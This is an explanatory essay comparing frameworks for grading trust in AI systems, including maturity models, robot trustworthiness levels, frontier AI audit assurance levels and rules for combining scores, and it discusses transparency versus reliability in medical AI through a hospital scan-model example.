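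Whether the model can reach the articulate level, the top one, depends on how the hospital interprets the survey's combined dimension of "explainability/transparency". The vendor can be transparent by disclosing its test results, its training data and the model's known faults, but it cannot explain individual marks. If this documentation is enough, the model can reach the top level once the contract specifies who is responsible for errors and how long the vendor will support the product. If the dimension requires explanations of individual marks, no model with inference opacity can reach the top level, however well it performs.

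The hospital now has a label for the model, "authentic", but still doesn't know which of four arrangements to choose, from leaving it switched off to letting it act alone. On the payoffs used earlier, a model that is right 99.5% of the time could act alone and one that is right 95% of the time would need spot checks, yet either might count as reliable. The framework lists dimensions without specifying how much of each is enough, and a cautious hospital that insisted on 99.9% accuracy would place the same model below the basic level. To turn the levels into permissions, the hospital would have to add its own estimates of gain and loss.

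### Whether the dimensions accumulate

A sequence of levels implies that a system at a higher level meets all the requirements of the lower ones. Some of the dimensions build on each other this way. For example, accountability depends partly on data governance, because the hospital can hardly hold anyone accountable for a wrong label in the training data unless somebody recorded who assigned it.

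Most pairs have no such order. A short list of rules for sorting scans could be completely explainable and wrong half the time, while the hospital's model is reliable but unexplainable. Explanations may even be most useful when reliability is poor. In Jacovi and colleagues' example, they were useful to a loan officer whose model did no better overall than a coin toss.

Some dimensions also conflict. The hospital needs to know patients' ethnicity to check whether the model misses more disease in some ethnic groups, but collecting it creates a new privacy risk. Privacy is also at risk if the vendor has to share its training scans so that outside researchers can reproduce its results. In the hospital's example, privacy is a basic dimension and fairness is an authentic one, so careless work towards the authentic level could drop the system below the basic level.

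A cumulative scale hides many differences between systems. If a system either meets each dimension or does not, ten dimensions give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible profiles. With four dimensions at the basic level and three at each of the other two, the profiles divide as follows.

| Level reached | Number of profiles |
|---|---|
| Below basic | 960 |
| Basic | 56 |
| Authentic | 7 |
| Articulate | 1 |

Nearly 94% of the profiles fall below the basic level. A system that meets nine dimensions and fails only on privacy is among them, so it ranks below a system that meets only the four basic dimensions. Real systems are not spread evenly over the profiles, so the share of actual products below basic could be much smaller. The system that meets nine dimensions would still rank lower, and moving dimensions between levels would only change which systems are affected. This ranking may be right if a privacy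 failure rules a product out, but then the hospital should treat privacy as a condition for using the product at all.

### Attitudes as grades for software

Flores and Solomon's kinds of trust describe the user, while the ten dimensions describe the software and the company behind it. A model's properties can justify authentic trust, but they can't make a user's trust authentic, so two radiologists can trust the same model in different ways. By Flores and Solomon's definitions, a radiologist who has read the test results and relies on the model only for scans from fixed machines has authentic trust, while one who has ignored repeated warnings about errors has blind trust.

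The kinds of trust aren't ordered by how much a person relies on the system either. The careless radiologist relies on the model more than the careful one. Arent Fox describes authentic trust as always qualified and limited, so a user who moves from simple to authentic trust may well rely on the system less. A hospital that reads "authentic" as permission to remove checks misunderstands the term, which describes a person who knows when to keep them.

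Flores and Solomon would probably have objected to grading machines in this way. On Arent Fox's account, they hold that trust is about building a relationship out of mutual expectations and commitments, not predicting what someone will do. Reliability and reproducibility, two of the survey's ten dimensions, are entirely about prediction. In their book *Building Trust*, the chapter "Understanding and Misunderstanding Trust" has a section headed "Trust and Reliance: The Mechanization of Trust". Accountability is also a problem, because *Creating Trust* dismisses the "devices for commitment" discussed by the political theorist Russell Hardin as substitutes for commitment, and a contract that fines the vendor for each missed tumour looks very much like such a device.

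This matters because the survey did more than borrow some convenient words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would accept talk of trust in robots only where it shares important features with trust between people. Authentic trust requires two parties who understand their obligations and can renegotiate them, and a scan classifier can do neither.

Arent Fox reports Solomon and Flores's view that institutions are human entities, which people can appeal to, negotiate with and depend on to fulfil commitments. The hospital can ask the vendor to warn it before each update, and the vendor can promise to do so and then keep or break that promise. These kinds of trust therefore suit the hospital's relationship with the vendor much better than its relationship with the model. Several dimensions belong mostly to the relationship with the vendor, including accountability,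 data governance and the part of sustainability that concerns future support. The hospital could reasonably assess them separately from the model's accuracy, because a single trust level would hide the difference between a reliable model from an evasive company and a mediocre model from an honest one.

### The best case for the framework

The philosopher Onora O'Neill connects the attitude of trust with the property of trustworthiness. *'You have to put a lot of trust in me'*, a paper on mental health apps, applies her account, in which well-placed trust follows a judgement that someone is trustworthy in a particular respect. A physician may be trustworthy at giving injections but not at repairing cars. O'Neill suggests judging people by their honesty, competence and reliability.

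If trust should follow a judgement of this kind, the survey's dimensions can provide evidence for that judgement. Generalizability and robustness are relevant to the model's competence, and reproducibility to its reliability. Honesty has no obvious meaning for a scan classifier, but transparency and accountability give the hospital some idea of whether the vendor is honest. The levels would then describe the kind of trust that the evidence could support, regardless of individual radiologists' attitudes.

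There is also a decent argument for putting articulate trust at the top, although Flores and Solomon did not. They had in mind people who talk to each other, and two people who negotiate their trust have already articulated it. But a hospital has hundreds of staff who come and go, so spelling out the terms is a further step. Suppose the radiologist who ran the tests knows never to rely on the model for portable scans, and has told only the colleagues on her shift. Her trust is well founded, but the hospital can lose what she knows when she changes jobs. If it writes the restriction into its procedures and the vendor's contract, the next radiologist will know about it too. On this reading, though, the top level adds a record that other people can use, which a better explanation of the model's marks would not provide.

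The framework may be most useful before a purchase. A buyer impressed by a high accuracy figure could easily forget to ask who labelled the training scans or what happens to patients' data. The framework's ten headings make that less likely, even if the buyer doesn't accept its three levels of trust.

### How later work has used it

*Trustworthy AI* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which has the same authors as the survey plus two others, develops the approach further. It describes trustworthiness as "deciding what to decide", another name for the meta-decision. But it sorts the desired properties into three groups (value, evaluation and selection) that correspond to the parts of a machine-learning system rather than to degrees of trust.

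Value corresponds to the *representation space*, the range of models that training could produce. Evaluation corresponds to the *loss function*, which measures how wrong a model is on the data, and selection to the *optimizer*, the procedure that picks a model with a low loss. When the developers of the scan model write the loss function, they might count a missed tumour as ten times worse than a false alarm. They would be making a judgement about patients' welfare before the hospital has seen the product. Optum's software went wrong at the same stage, when its developers used the cost of care as a proxy for need.

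This version gives a user more to investigate than the three levels do, because each group points to a choice a developer made. It is most helpful to people who build their own models, because a hospital that buys a finished product can ask about the loss function but usually can't change it.

Wu and colleagues use the framework to formulate a prediction model for an investment decision about credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, in the technology sector. An investor forecasting company defaults has a fairly clear measure of success and no patients' privacy to protect, so the example does not test the harder conflicts between dimensions.

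The list of properties has changed as well. The properties that *Trustworthy AI* requires of a data set include accuracy and usability, neither of which appears by name among the survey's ten dimensions. More importantly, the decision context and the data now determine which properties to include. This is sensible because an investor and a hospital need different things. But if someone combined this approach with the survey's levels, two systems could reach the same level by meeting different requirements. A hospital comparing them would need to see each system's list of requirements as well as its level.

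## How scored trust scales are built

A hospital can use the scale of basic, authentic and articulate trust to decide what to ask about a system, but the scale doesn't specify how good the answers must be. Other scales produce scores. Building a scored scale takes six steps: specify the task, choose the dimensions to grade, write criteria for each level, score a system against those criteria, decide whether to combine the scores, and state when the result expires. Designers differ most on the last two steps.

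### Fixing the task

In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), who work mainly at the US national laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos, start with the person who will use the system. They call that person's job the *user task*. An AI system can perform various *system tasks*, such as summarising text or answering questions. The *target task* is the set of system tasks the person will use for the job, and the scores apply only to the target task.

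In the main example, an analyst has to judge whether reports show compliance with nuclear nonproliferation agreements. The chatbot's target task is answering nuclear science questions. A curious student might ask it the same questions but would need much less assurance about the answers.

For the hospital, the user task is diagnosing patients, and the target task might be closing cases based on a "normal" mark. A vendor's accuracy figures from other hospitals describe a system task. They are useful only if that accuracy carries over to this hospital's scans and improves its radiologists' diagnoses, and Steinmetz and colleagues warn that relying on general performance measures often means assuming both. Such a narrow target takes more work, since a system with three uses may need three sets of scores.

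### Choosing dimensions and writing criteria

The Sandia model has five dimensions, which its designers matched against the factors in about a dozen earlier accounts of trust. Each dimension has four levels: not addressed, basic, systematic and comprehensive. The table summarizes the main criteria.

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | Performance unknown | Results on at least one similar task | Systematic tests on the target task, with an estimate of uncertainty | Known performance in every relevant respect, including how well people do their job with the system |
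| Bias and robustness quantification | No measurements | At least one measurement of each | Several measurements on the target task; users know where the system works | Measurements of all known kinds, with the error that each source of bias causes |
| Transparency | Users can't tell how inputs lead to outputs | Users have a rough idea of how outputs arise | Users have a faithful but approximate idea | Users have an accurate idea and can nearly always make sense of a result |
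| Safety and security | No guardrails or attention to security | Some protections, which users can't verify | Tested guardrails; only trusted parties see users' inputs | Protection against sophisticated misuse and all known threats |
| Usability | No interface, or one for developers | A basic interface with some training or documentation | Formal usability tests and thorough training | An interface that adapts to each user |

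An expert who knows the system scores each dimension separately. The system has to meet every criterion for a level, so missing one can lower a dimension's score however well the system does on the rest. Steinmetz and colleagues consider level 4 aspirational for most systems. For many uses, level 1, 2 or 3 is the right target, and some criteria may be irrelevant.

### Scoring two systems

Steinmetz and colleagues demonstrate the model on two systems. One is ChatGPT, used to help nonproliferation analysts and running GPT-4, an OpenAI model long since replaced by newer ones. The other is a set of PhaseNet models, trained on Italian data, that detect the arrival of earthquake waves in recordings from ground sensors.

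| Dimension | ChatGPT with GPT-4 | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 2: general benchmarks, none on nuclear science | 3: tests on the target data, with uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness quantification | 2: some study of both, but not on nuclear questions | 1: some measurement of bias, none of robustness |
| Transparency | 1: no access to the model's weights | 2: experts can experiment with the model |
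| Safety and security | 2: guardrails that users have to take on trust | 1: left to whoever uses the model |
| Usability | 3: easy interface, good documentation | 1: requires programming skills |

ChatGPT scored 2 for performance because the only public set of nuclear science questions the researchers could point to had just 100 questions, and because ChatGPT gave the analyst no measure of how uncertain its answers were. It received this score although it stood seventh on a popular public ranking of chatbots. PhaseNet scored 3 even though it finds only about 80% of the signals it should, give or take five percentage points.

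This is because the dimension grades how well people know a system's performance, not how good that performance is. A model that is wrong half the time could reach level 4 if its developers had measured its errors thoroughly enough. This makes sense because a hospital can set a trust level for a mediocre model whose accuracy it knows, but not for a brilliant one that nobody has tested on its patients. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore want users to see the scores next to the performance figures.

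The other dimensions work in different ways. PhaseNet's developers could raise its performance score by testing the software more, without changing it. Raising its safety score would require building guardrails, and raising its usability score would require a better interface. In the terms used earlier, the performance score is an assurance level, because it reflects how good the evidence is. The safety and usability scores are closer to trustworthiness levels, because they depend more on the product itself.

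### Trustworthiness levels for robots

Yang, Chen and colleagues deliberately combine evidence and quality in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026). Their six levels grade how strong a claim about a robot's trustworthiness the evidence can support.

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0: none | No claim, however impressive the demonstrations |
| T1: constrained | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour under constant human supervision, with independent limits on speed, force and workspace |
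| T2: partial | Selected skills, with monitoring while the robot runs and the ability to stop; people must still be ready to step in |
| T3: conditional | A complete task under specified conditions, including noticing when those conditions no longer hold and asking for help in time |
| T4: high | Several tasks in a validated domain, including a defined set of failures that the robot handles without immediate human help |
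| T5: sustained | A justified claim that stays justified while tasks, models and conditions change |

A trust level applies to a particular combination of robot, task, surroundings and supervision. A robot that repeats one guarded sequence in a fenced-off area could be at T1. A warehouse robot that picks and places known types of object in validated workspaces could be at T3, but it would not automatically keep that level if it moved to a public building or got a new gripper.

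Yang and colleagues assess five dimensions: capability, safety and remaining risk, the dependability of the whole machine, the strength of the evidence, and governance during use. A robot's level cannot be higher than its least well supported safety-critical dimension allows. A robot with a very general AI model may stay at T1 or T2 because nobody monitors it properly, while a simple industrial machine with extensive validation reaches T4. They don't say which of the five dimensions count as safety-critical, which makes the rule harder to apply. They do say that safeguards can't make up for a robot that fails at its job, which suggests that weak capability should limit the level too.

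The claim at T4 covers a fairly stable configuration. T5 adds that the operator has a reliable process for deciding, after each change, whether the old evidence still justifies what the robot may do. It doesn't mean that the robot is safe everywhere.

### Assurance levels for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, which depends largely on how much the company lets the auditor see.

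| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Standard tests found no glaring problems | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months | Partial access to the systems' internals, safety records and staff | The company followed its policies in the areas sampled | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
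| AAL-3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | The finding is very likely true, and most concealment would have come to light | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The finding holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

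At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion might be that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. An AAL-3 audit covers the whole company, but Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the US and China.

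Like any assurance level, an AAL indicates how much confidence a finding deserves, not how favourable it is. A customer should therefore take a finding of very poor safeguards at AAL-3 more seriously than a favourable finding at AAL-1.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 but were unsure when AAL-3 and AAL-4 would, possibly in 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

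### A scale on which higher is not better

On the scales for robots and audits, a higher level means a stronger claim or a surer finding. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) reject a single scale in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. Two of the four researchers had earlier published a five-level maturity model for AI in software engineering. After interviewing 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence, the team replaced the single scale with a "health check" of eight dimensions, each with five levels.

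One dimension is containment, or how far an organisation isolates the AI from the rest of its software. Level 1 means no isolation. At level 5, the highest score, the organisation never trusts the AI, and independent "guardian" systems check its output.

This doesn't have to mean the organisation relies on AI less. Suppose the hospital requires a second, independently built model to agree before a "normal" mark closes a case. It may reasonably let the two models together do more than it would let either do alone, provided they don't make the same mistakes.

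Bosch and colleagues propose that an organisation is healthy when the authority it gives AI matches four other dimensions: assurance, data quality, containment and human oversight. If it gives AI more authority than these support, it takes risks it can't control. In one government organisation, about 94% of staff used generative AI before the policies on it were finished. If it gives AI less authority than these support, it invests in safeguards it hardly uses. A bank in the study had strict controls but used AI only for suggestions that a person approved, and the interviewee there accepted the lost value in exchange for lower risk.

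The same score can also be adequate for one use and too low for another. A company that makes driver-assistance systems and one that plans airline crews both scored level 3 for assurance. The driver-assistance company was aiming for no more than one failure in 100 million hours, so level 3 was far too low. The crew planners could watch the results and correct mistakes, so level 3 was probably adequate for them.

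The matching idea is still a hypothesis, as Bosch and colleagues say, and 18 interviews can't test whether mismatched organisations have more accidents. Some of the top levels describe what interviewees hoped for. For example, no organisation in the study had reached level 4 or 5 for keeping up its workforce's skills.

### Combining the scores

A manager with five or eight scores will often want to combine them into one number. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. A *compensatory* rule, such as an average, lets strength in one dimension offset weakness in another. A *non-compensatory* rule, such as taking the minimum, limits the result if any critical dimension has a poor score.

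Steinmetz and colleagues don't combine their scores, but the two sets can show how an average differs from a minimum. ChatGPT's scores of 2, 2, 1, 2 and 3 average 2.0, and PhaseNet's scores of 3, 1, 2, 1 and 1 average 1.6, so the average ranks ChatGPT higher even though PhaseNet's performance is better known. The minimum is 1 for both, although ChatGPT has only one dimension at level 1 and PhaseNet has three.

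The average also depends on the weights. If performance counted for more than three sevenths of the total and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, PhaseNet would score higher. The scores give no basis for judging whether that weight is right.

Averaging levels is also a problem because the numbers only put the levels in order. A system with levels 3 and 1 on two dimensions ties with one that has 2 and 2, but the uneven system would win if the designers had numbered the same four levels 1, 2, 4 and 8. Averaging treats the step from "not addressed" to "basic" as equal to the step from "basic" to "systematic", but no one has shown that these steps are the same size.

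Changing the weights can't stop an average from hiding a serious failure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves this for any weighted average in which every dimension has some weight. Suppose a system scores 0 on one critical dimension with weight *w* and 1 on everything else, so its average is 1 − *w*. A second system that scores slightly less than 1 − *w* on every dimension ranks lower, although it is better on the critical one. With five equal weights, the first system averages 0.8 and ranks above one that scores 0.7 throughout. The paper concludes that a combined score can be used to rank systems that have already met the safety requirements, but not to show that they meet them.

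NASA switched from an average to a minimum for a related purpose, judging how far to believe computer simulations. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Babula, Bertch and colleagues, describes the standard, which the agency issued in 2008 as one of its responses to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The standard grades eight factors from 0 to 4 and uses the lowest grade as the overall score. Early drafts used a weighted average, but a NASA engineering board replaced it with the minimum in the final review. Five of the factors are still scored by averaging, and peer review can supply up to 30% of the score for each. A factor with no adequate evidence but the best possible review can therefore score 1.2 instead of 0.

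A designer can also combine the two rules. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with software tools), takes a weighted average of ten scores out of 100, but caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other critical scores is 29.9 or lower. The cap stops high scores elsewhere from hiding a serious failure, but it also means a tiny difference in one score can sharply change the total. Suppose security has a weight of 0.10 and the other nine scores are all 90. A security score of 30 gives a total of 84, while 29.9 gives a total of 30. The error in any realistic security test is likely to be much larger than a tenth of a point, so chance could determine whether an agent near the threshold is capped.

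Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a range of rules for combining scores, from the minimum through the average to the maximum. In one example, a language model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factual accuracy, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The average is 0.79 and the minimum is 0.41. Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, applied from the best score to the worst, give 0.71. Gilda and Gilda recommend the minimum as the default where safety is at stake, but they don't insist on it. They object to evaluators who use an average without saying that they made a choice.

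They also suggest how to choose a formula. The minimum fits if failure in one dimension makes another meaningless, as when a fluent and coherent answer is false. If the dimensions fail independently, as a model's English and Spanish might, a low score in one need not lower the others. The hospital may then do better to narrow the task, as it could with its portable machines, than to look for the right formula.

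The choice between the average and the minimum can matter a great deal. Gilda and Gilda applied both rules to a public Stanford leaderboard of 54 language models and ten tests, and the top five models by average and the top five by minimum had no model in common. However, the minimum depended on the tests' units as well as on the models. The weakest result in that set was 0.26 on a translation test that uses BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations and tends to give even good translations scores well below 1. The minimum of a BLEU score and an exam result therefore mostly shows which test has the harsher scale.

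*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) describes averaging as reasonable for several data sets that measure the same narrow quality, but troublesome across different qualities because it ignores what users care about. The hospital could safely average a model's results on three sets of blurred scans, but it shouldn't average the result with a privacy score.

For decisions about use, a separate requirement for each dimension works better than either rule. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues for this approach, with each requirement set to suit the risks and the users. Suppose the hospital requires at least level 2 on every dimension of the Sandia model, and at least level 3 for performance and for bias and robustness because of its trouble with portable machines.

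| Hypothetical product | Scores, in the order used above | Average | Minimum | Meets the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 2.4 | 2 | Yes |
| B | 4, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3.2 | 2 | No |

Product B has the higher average score, and the products tie on the minimum. Only the requirements show that B's developers haven't established where it works and where it doesn't, which is what this hospital needs to know.

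### When a score lapses

A score describes a system as it was when someone assessed it. The Sandia criteria include no expiry date, so a hospital that used them would have to add its own. The other designers offer two approaches, one based on events and one on dates.

Yang and colleagues rely mostly on events to decide when a robot loses its level. This can happen if its evidence expires, its monitoring stops working, an incident remains unresolved, or its configuration or operating domain changes. Many such changes cause no visible failure, such as retraining the model, updating the firmware, recalibrating a sensor, fitting a new tool or admitting new kinds of user. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the robot's body or core behaviour may require a new evaluation.

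Brundage and colleagues want each audit certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to drop automatically when one of them changes materially. They admit that there is no agreed definition of a material change. A loose definition would let important changes through, but a strict one would leave certificates permanently under review because AI companies update their systems so often.

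Gilda and Gilda propose giving evidence an expiry date. Ratings from crowd workers might stay valid for weeks, a controlled study for months, and a mathematical proof indefinitely. After that date, the result counts as uncertain, not disproved. They discuss the objection that developers could rerun an easy test just to renew the date. To prevent this from inflating trust, they cap how much confidence weak kinds of evidence can provide, however recent it is.

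The hospital probably needs both a date and a list of events, because a date alone wouldn't account for a scanner the hospital replaced the day after the test, and a list wouldn't cover slow changes that nobody records, such as a gradual shift in which patients the local doctors refer.

### Subjective criteria and missing thresholds

Many of the criteria leave a lot to judgement. In the Sandia model, for example, an expert has to decide whether users' understanding of a system is "coarse" or "faithful but approximate". Steinmetz and colleagues concede that some criteria are subjective, which they attribute to designing the model for many kinds of system. They recommend the model for prompting and structuring conversations between developers and users, and report that it has been very useful for that. This is a fair defence of a discussion aid, but it wouldn't help a hospital settle a dispute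 with a vendor over whether a product had the "level 3 transparency" their contract required.

They scored both examples themselves and give no figures on whether other experts would agree. Using the minimum score guards against hidden weaknesses, but it also lets one debatable judgement determine the whole result. For example, ChatGPT got 1 for transparency because users couldn't access the model's weights, but it could explain its answers when asked, and another expert might have decided that this gave users a rough enough idea of how it works for level 2. The average would then rise from 2.0 to 2.2, while the minimum would double from 1 to 2.

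The robot levels have a different gap, because they specify what kind of evidence each level needs but not how low the failure rate must be. Two manufacturers could both claim T3 for their warehouse robots even if one's robot drops a box every hour and the other's drops one every month. Yang and colleagues argue that no single threshold could suit every kind of robot, and that standards for each field should set the thresholds, the required tests and the grounds for downgrading. They present the levels as a tool for analysis, not as a certification scheme. Until such standards exist, a manufacturer's claimed T level means little without supporting figures.

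More precise criteria reduce disagreement between assessors, but they sometimes make the scores less sensible. NASA chose factors that its engineers thought they could assess objectively, yet Babula and colleagues found "shades of gray" when they applied the scale to a simulation of the James Webb Space Telescope. There, a team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was to check the contractor's work by building its own simulations. This earned only level 2 for peer review because Goddard also managed the project. Identical work by another NASA centre would have earned level 4. Any two assessors would agree on those scores, and independence does matter, but two levels is a large penalty when the only difference is which centre the reviewers work at.

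The AALs avoid some of the difficulty because many of their criteria concern access. Checking whether an auditor could inspect a model's weights is much easier than checking whether a user's understanding is faithful. But access shows only what the auditor could examine, so Brundage and colleagues also want accreditation for auditors and, at AAL-3, an oversight body that can inspect the audit.

Bosch and colleagues report no coefficient for how consistently their three teams coded the interviews, on the grounds that researchers dispute the value of such figures in this kind of qualitative work and that the teams had applied the interview guide in slightly different ways. They point instead to the themes that the teams found independently. Those themes give some support to the choice of eight dimensions, but they do not show whether two assessors would put the same organisation at the same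 level. Designers could test this fairly easily by having separate teams score the same system from the same documents and publishing both sets of scores.

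## Whether a high trust level requires an explanation

The scales described so far leave open whether a model can reach the top level without explaining its outputs. If it can't, the hospital's scan model could never close a case by itself, however accurate it was. Some researchers accept this limit, some think that evidence of reliability can replace an explanation, and others would look for trustworthiness in the people and institutions around the model.

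### Arguments for requiring transparency

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that transparency is necessary for trust. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can properly trust a system only if they can judge that it is trustworthy.
2. They can't judge this without understanding how the system reaches its conclusions.
3. Deep-learning systems are largely beyond human comprehension.
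4. So people can't properly trust these systems as they stand.

Von Eschenbach doubts that current techniques for opening the black box make AI systems much clearer to most observers. Von Eschenbach therefore recommends making the surrounding system of people, organisations and technology more trustworthy, and letting trust in the AI follow from that.

The second premise is the most disputed. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, uses two examples to show that people can trust black boxes. Doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker but gradually stop. A defender of the premise could reply that engineers understand pacemakers, whereas nobody understands the scan model. The examples show that users can trust a device without understanding it themselves, but not that they can trust one nobody understands.

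Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reaches a stricter conclusion without a theory of trust. Rudin argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with *interpretable* models, which they can follow directly, rather than with black boxes that have separate explanations added afterwards, known as *post hoc* explanations. Rudin's reasons are that post hoc explanations are unreliable and can mislead, that interpretable models supply their own explanations, which are faithful to what the models compute, and that choosing an interpretable model need not reduce accuracy.

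Rudin supports the first premise by arguing that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the model unnecessary. A simpler explanation must leave something out or get something wrong. The third premise matters just as much, because without it the argument would imply that patients should accept more errors in return for clarity. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and said in a 2020 talk that understanding a model helps people find its faults and make it more accurate.

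Whether this holds has to be tested for each task. Hatherley and colleagues report that transparent models have sometimes struggled to match black boxes on complex tasks. With the payoffs used earlier, a black box that is right 99.5% of the time is worth about 4.3 per scan if it acts alone. An interpretable model that is right 98% of the time is worth at most 3.3, with spot checks. If the interpretable model also reached 99.5%, the hospital would have no reason to buy the black box. Rudin's argument is therefore a good reason for buyers to ask for an interpretable alternative, but it settles the choice only where a good enough one exists.

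There is also a moral case against requiring an explanation. Some researchers call prioritising interpretability at the cost of accuracy a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

### Reliability without insight

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, accepts that the most powerful techniques often trade explanation for accuracy, but argues that medicine already does the same. Doctors often have incomplete knowledge of causes, so being able to produce and verify good results can matter more than being able to explain them.

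In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma defend a similar view using *computational reliabilism*, a theory Durán had developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). According to the theory, people are justified in believing an algorithm's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, if a system that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right even if nobody can trace the calculation.

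Establishing reliability is the hard part. Durán and Jongsma reuse four *reliability indicators* from the earlier work. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the scan model.

| Indicator | What it involves | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing results with known solutions and with real data | Comparing marks with confirmed diagnoses |
| Robustness analysis | Checking whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact | Checking that marks survive small changes in model design |
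| History of implementations | Learning from methods that have succeeded or failed before | Asking how similar models fared in other hospitals |
| Expert knowledge | Using experts' judgement of the system | Having radiologists review the labels and the errors |

A good record alone does not justify a high trust level. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) treats reliability as a propensity to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. Even if the scan model made 2,000 correct marks in summer, the hospital would still need a reason to expect correct marks during a winter outbreak of pneumonia.

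Durán's main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored an impressive 0.954 on AUC, the measure of ranking described earlier. Durán takes this to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, which is not quite what AUC measures. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it hadn't simply memorised the photographs.

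Durán nevertheless considers the network unreliable. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to what researchers know about either. It found a pattern in the photographs that matched the labels, which doesn't justify believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. A hospital could make a similar mistake if its test labels recorded what busy radiologists wrote rather than what the patients turned out to have.

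The example also shows that computational reliabilism still requires someone to know what the labels mean and whether the inputs could plausibly reveal what the labels describe, even though nobody has to follow the network's internal steps. Durán concedes in a footnote that a supporter of post hoc explanations could use them to show that the network ignored scientifically relevant features. Transparency might therefore also have exposed the problem.

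Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency can't solve the problem it is meant to solve. Suppose a second program explains the scan model with a coloured map of each image. The radiologist needs a reason to believe the map shows what the model did, and the second program may be as opaque as the model. Explaining that program would take a third, and so on.

This regress is less damaging than it looks. If the explanation is a short list of rules, a radiologist can read it in full, and only its match to the model remains uncertain. Tests can give some evidence about that match. But the argument shows that a post hoc explanation needs evidence of its own reliability. The argument doesn't affect Rudin's proposal, because an interpretable model needs no second program to explain it.

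Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They present their theory as not requiring it, but in the same article they call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, published the same year, they describe the theory as a genuine alternative to transparency that doesn't require examining the algorithm's inner workings. Their view is most coherent if transparency is one useful indicator of reliability among several.

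According to the reply, the theory also "delivers different degrees of trust" depending on the indicators, which suits a scale of trust levels. But the reply doesn't rank the indicators or specify how many a given level needs. Ganapini (2021) calls the indicators "still quite unclear" in a summary of *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*.

### Believing an output and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma think that a justified belief in an output isn't enough to justify acting on it. In one of their examples, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can believe the algorithm and say they are putting safety first. They disagree about how to weigh overtreatment against undertreatment,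 and the algorithm's reliability can't settle that.

Ganapini distinguishes *doxastic trust* (believing what a system says) from *pragmatic trust* (treating it as sufficient reason for a decision). In Coleman's rule, the reliability indicators help to estimate *p*, while the gain and the loss depend on what people value. The two aren't perfectly separate, because a label such as "high risk" already contains a judgement about how much risk is too much. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear".

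Durán and Jongsma defend black boxes, but they conclude that doctors should not follow even a reliable algorithm blindly and that people should stay involved in decisions. They would therefore object to many uses at the highest trust level, though not because the model is opaque, since they would also object to an explainable model that chose treatments alone. Blackman reviews arguments about explainability in medicine and similarly finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

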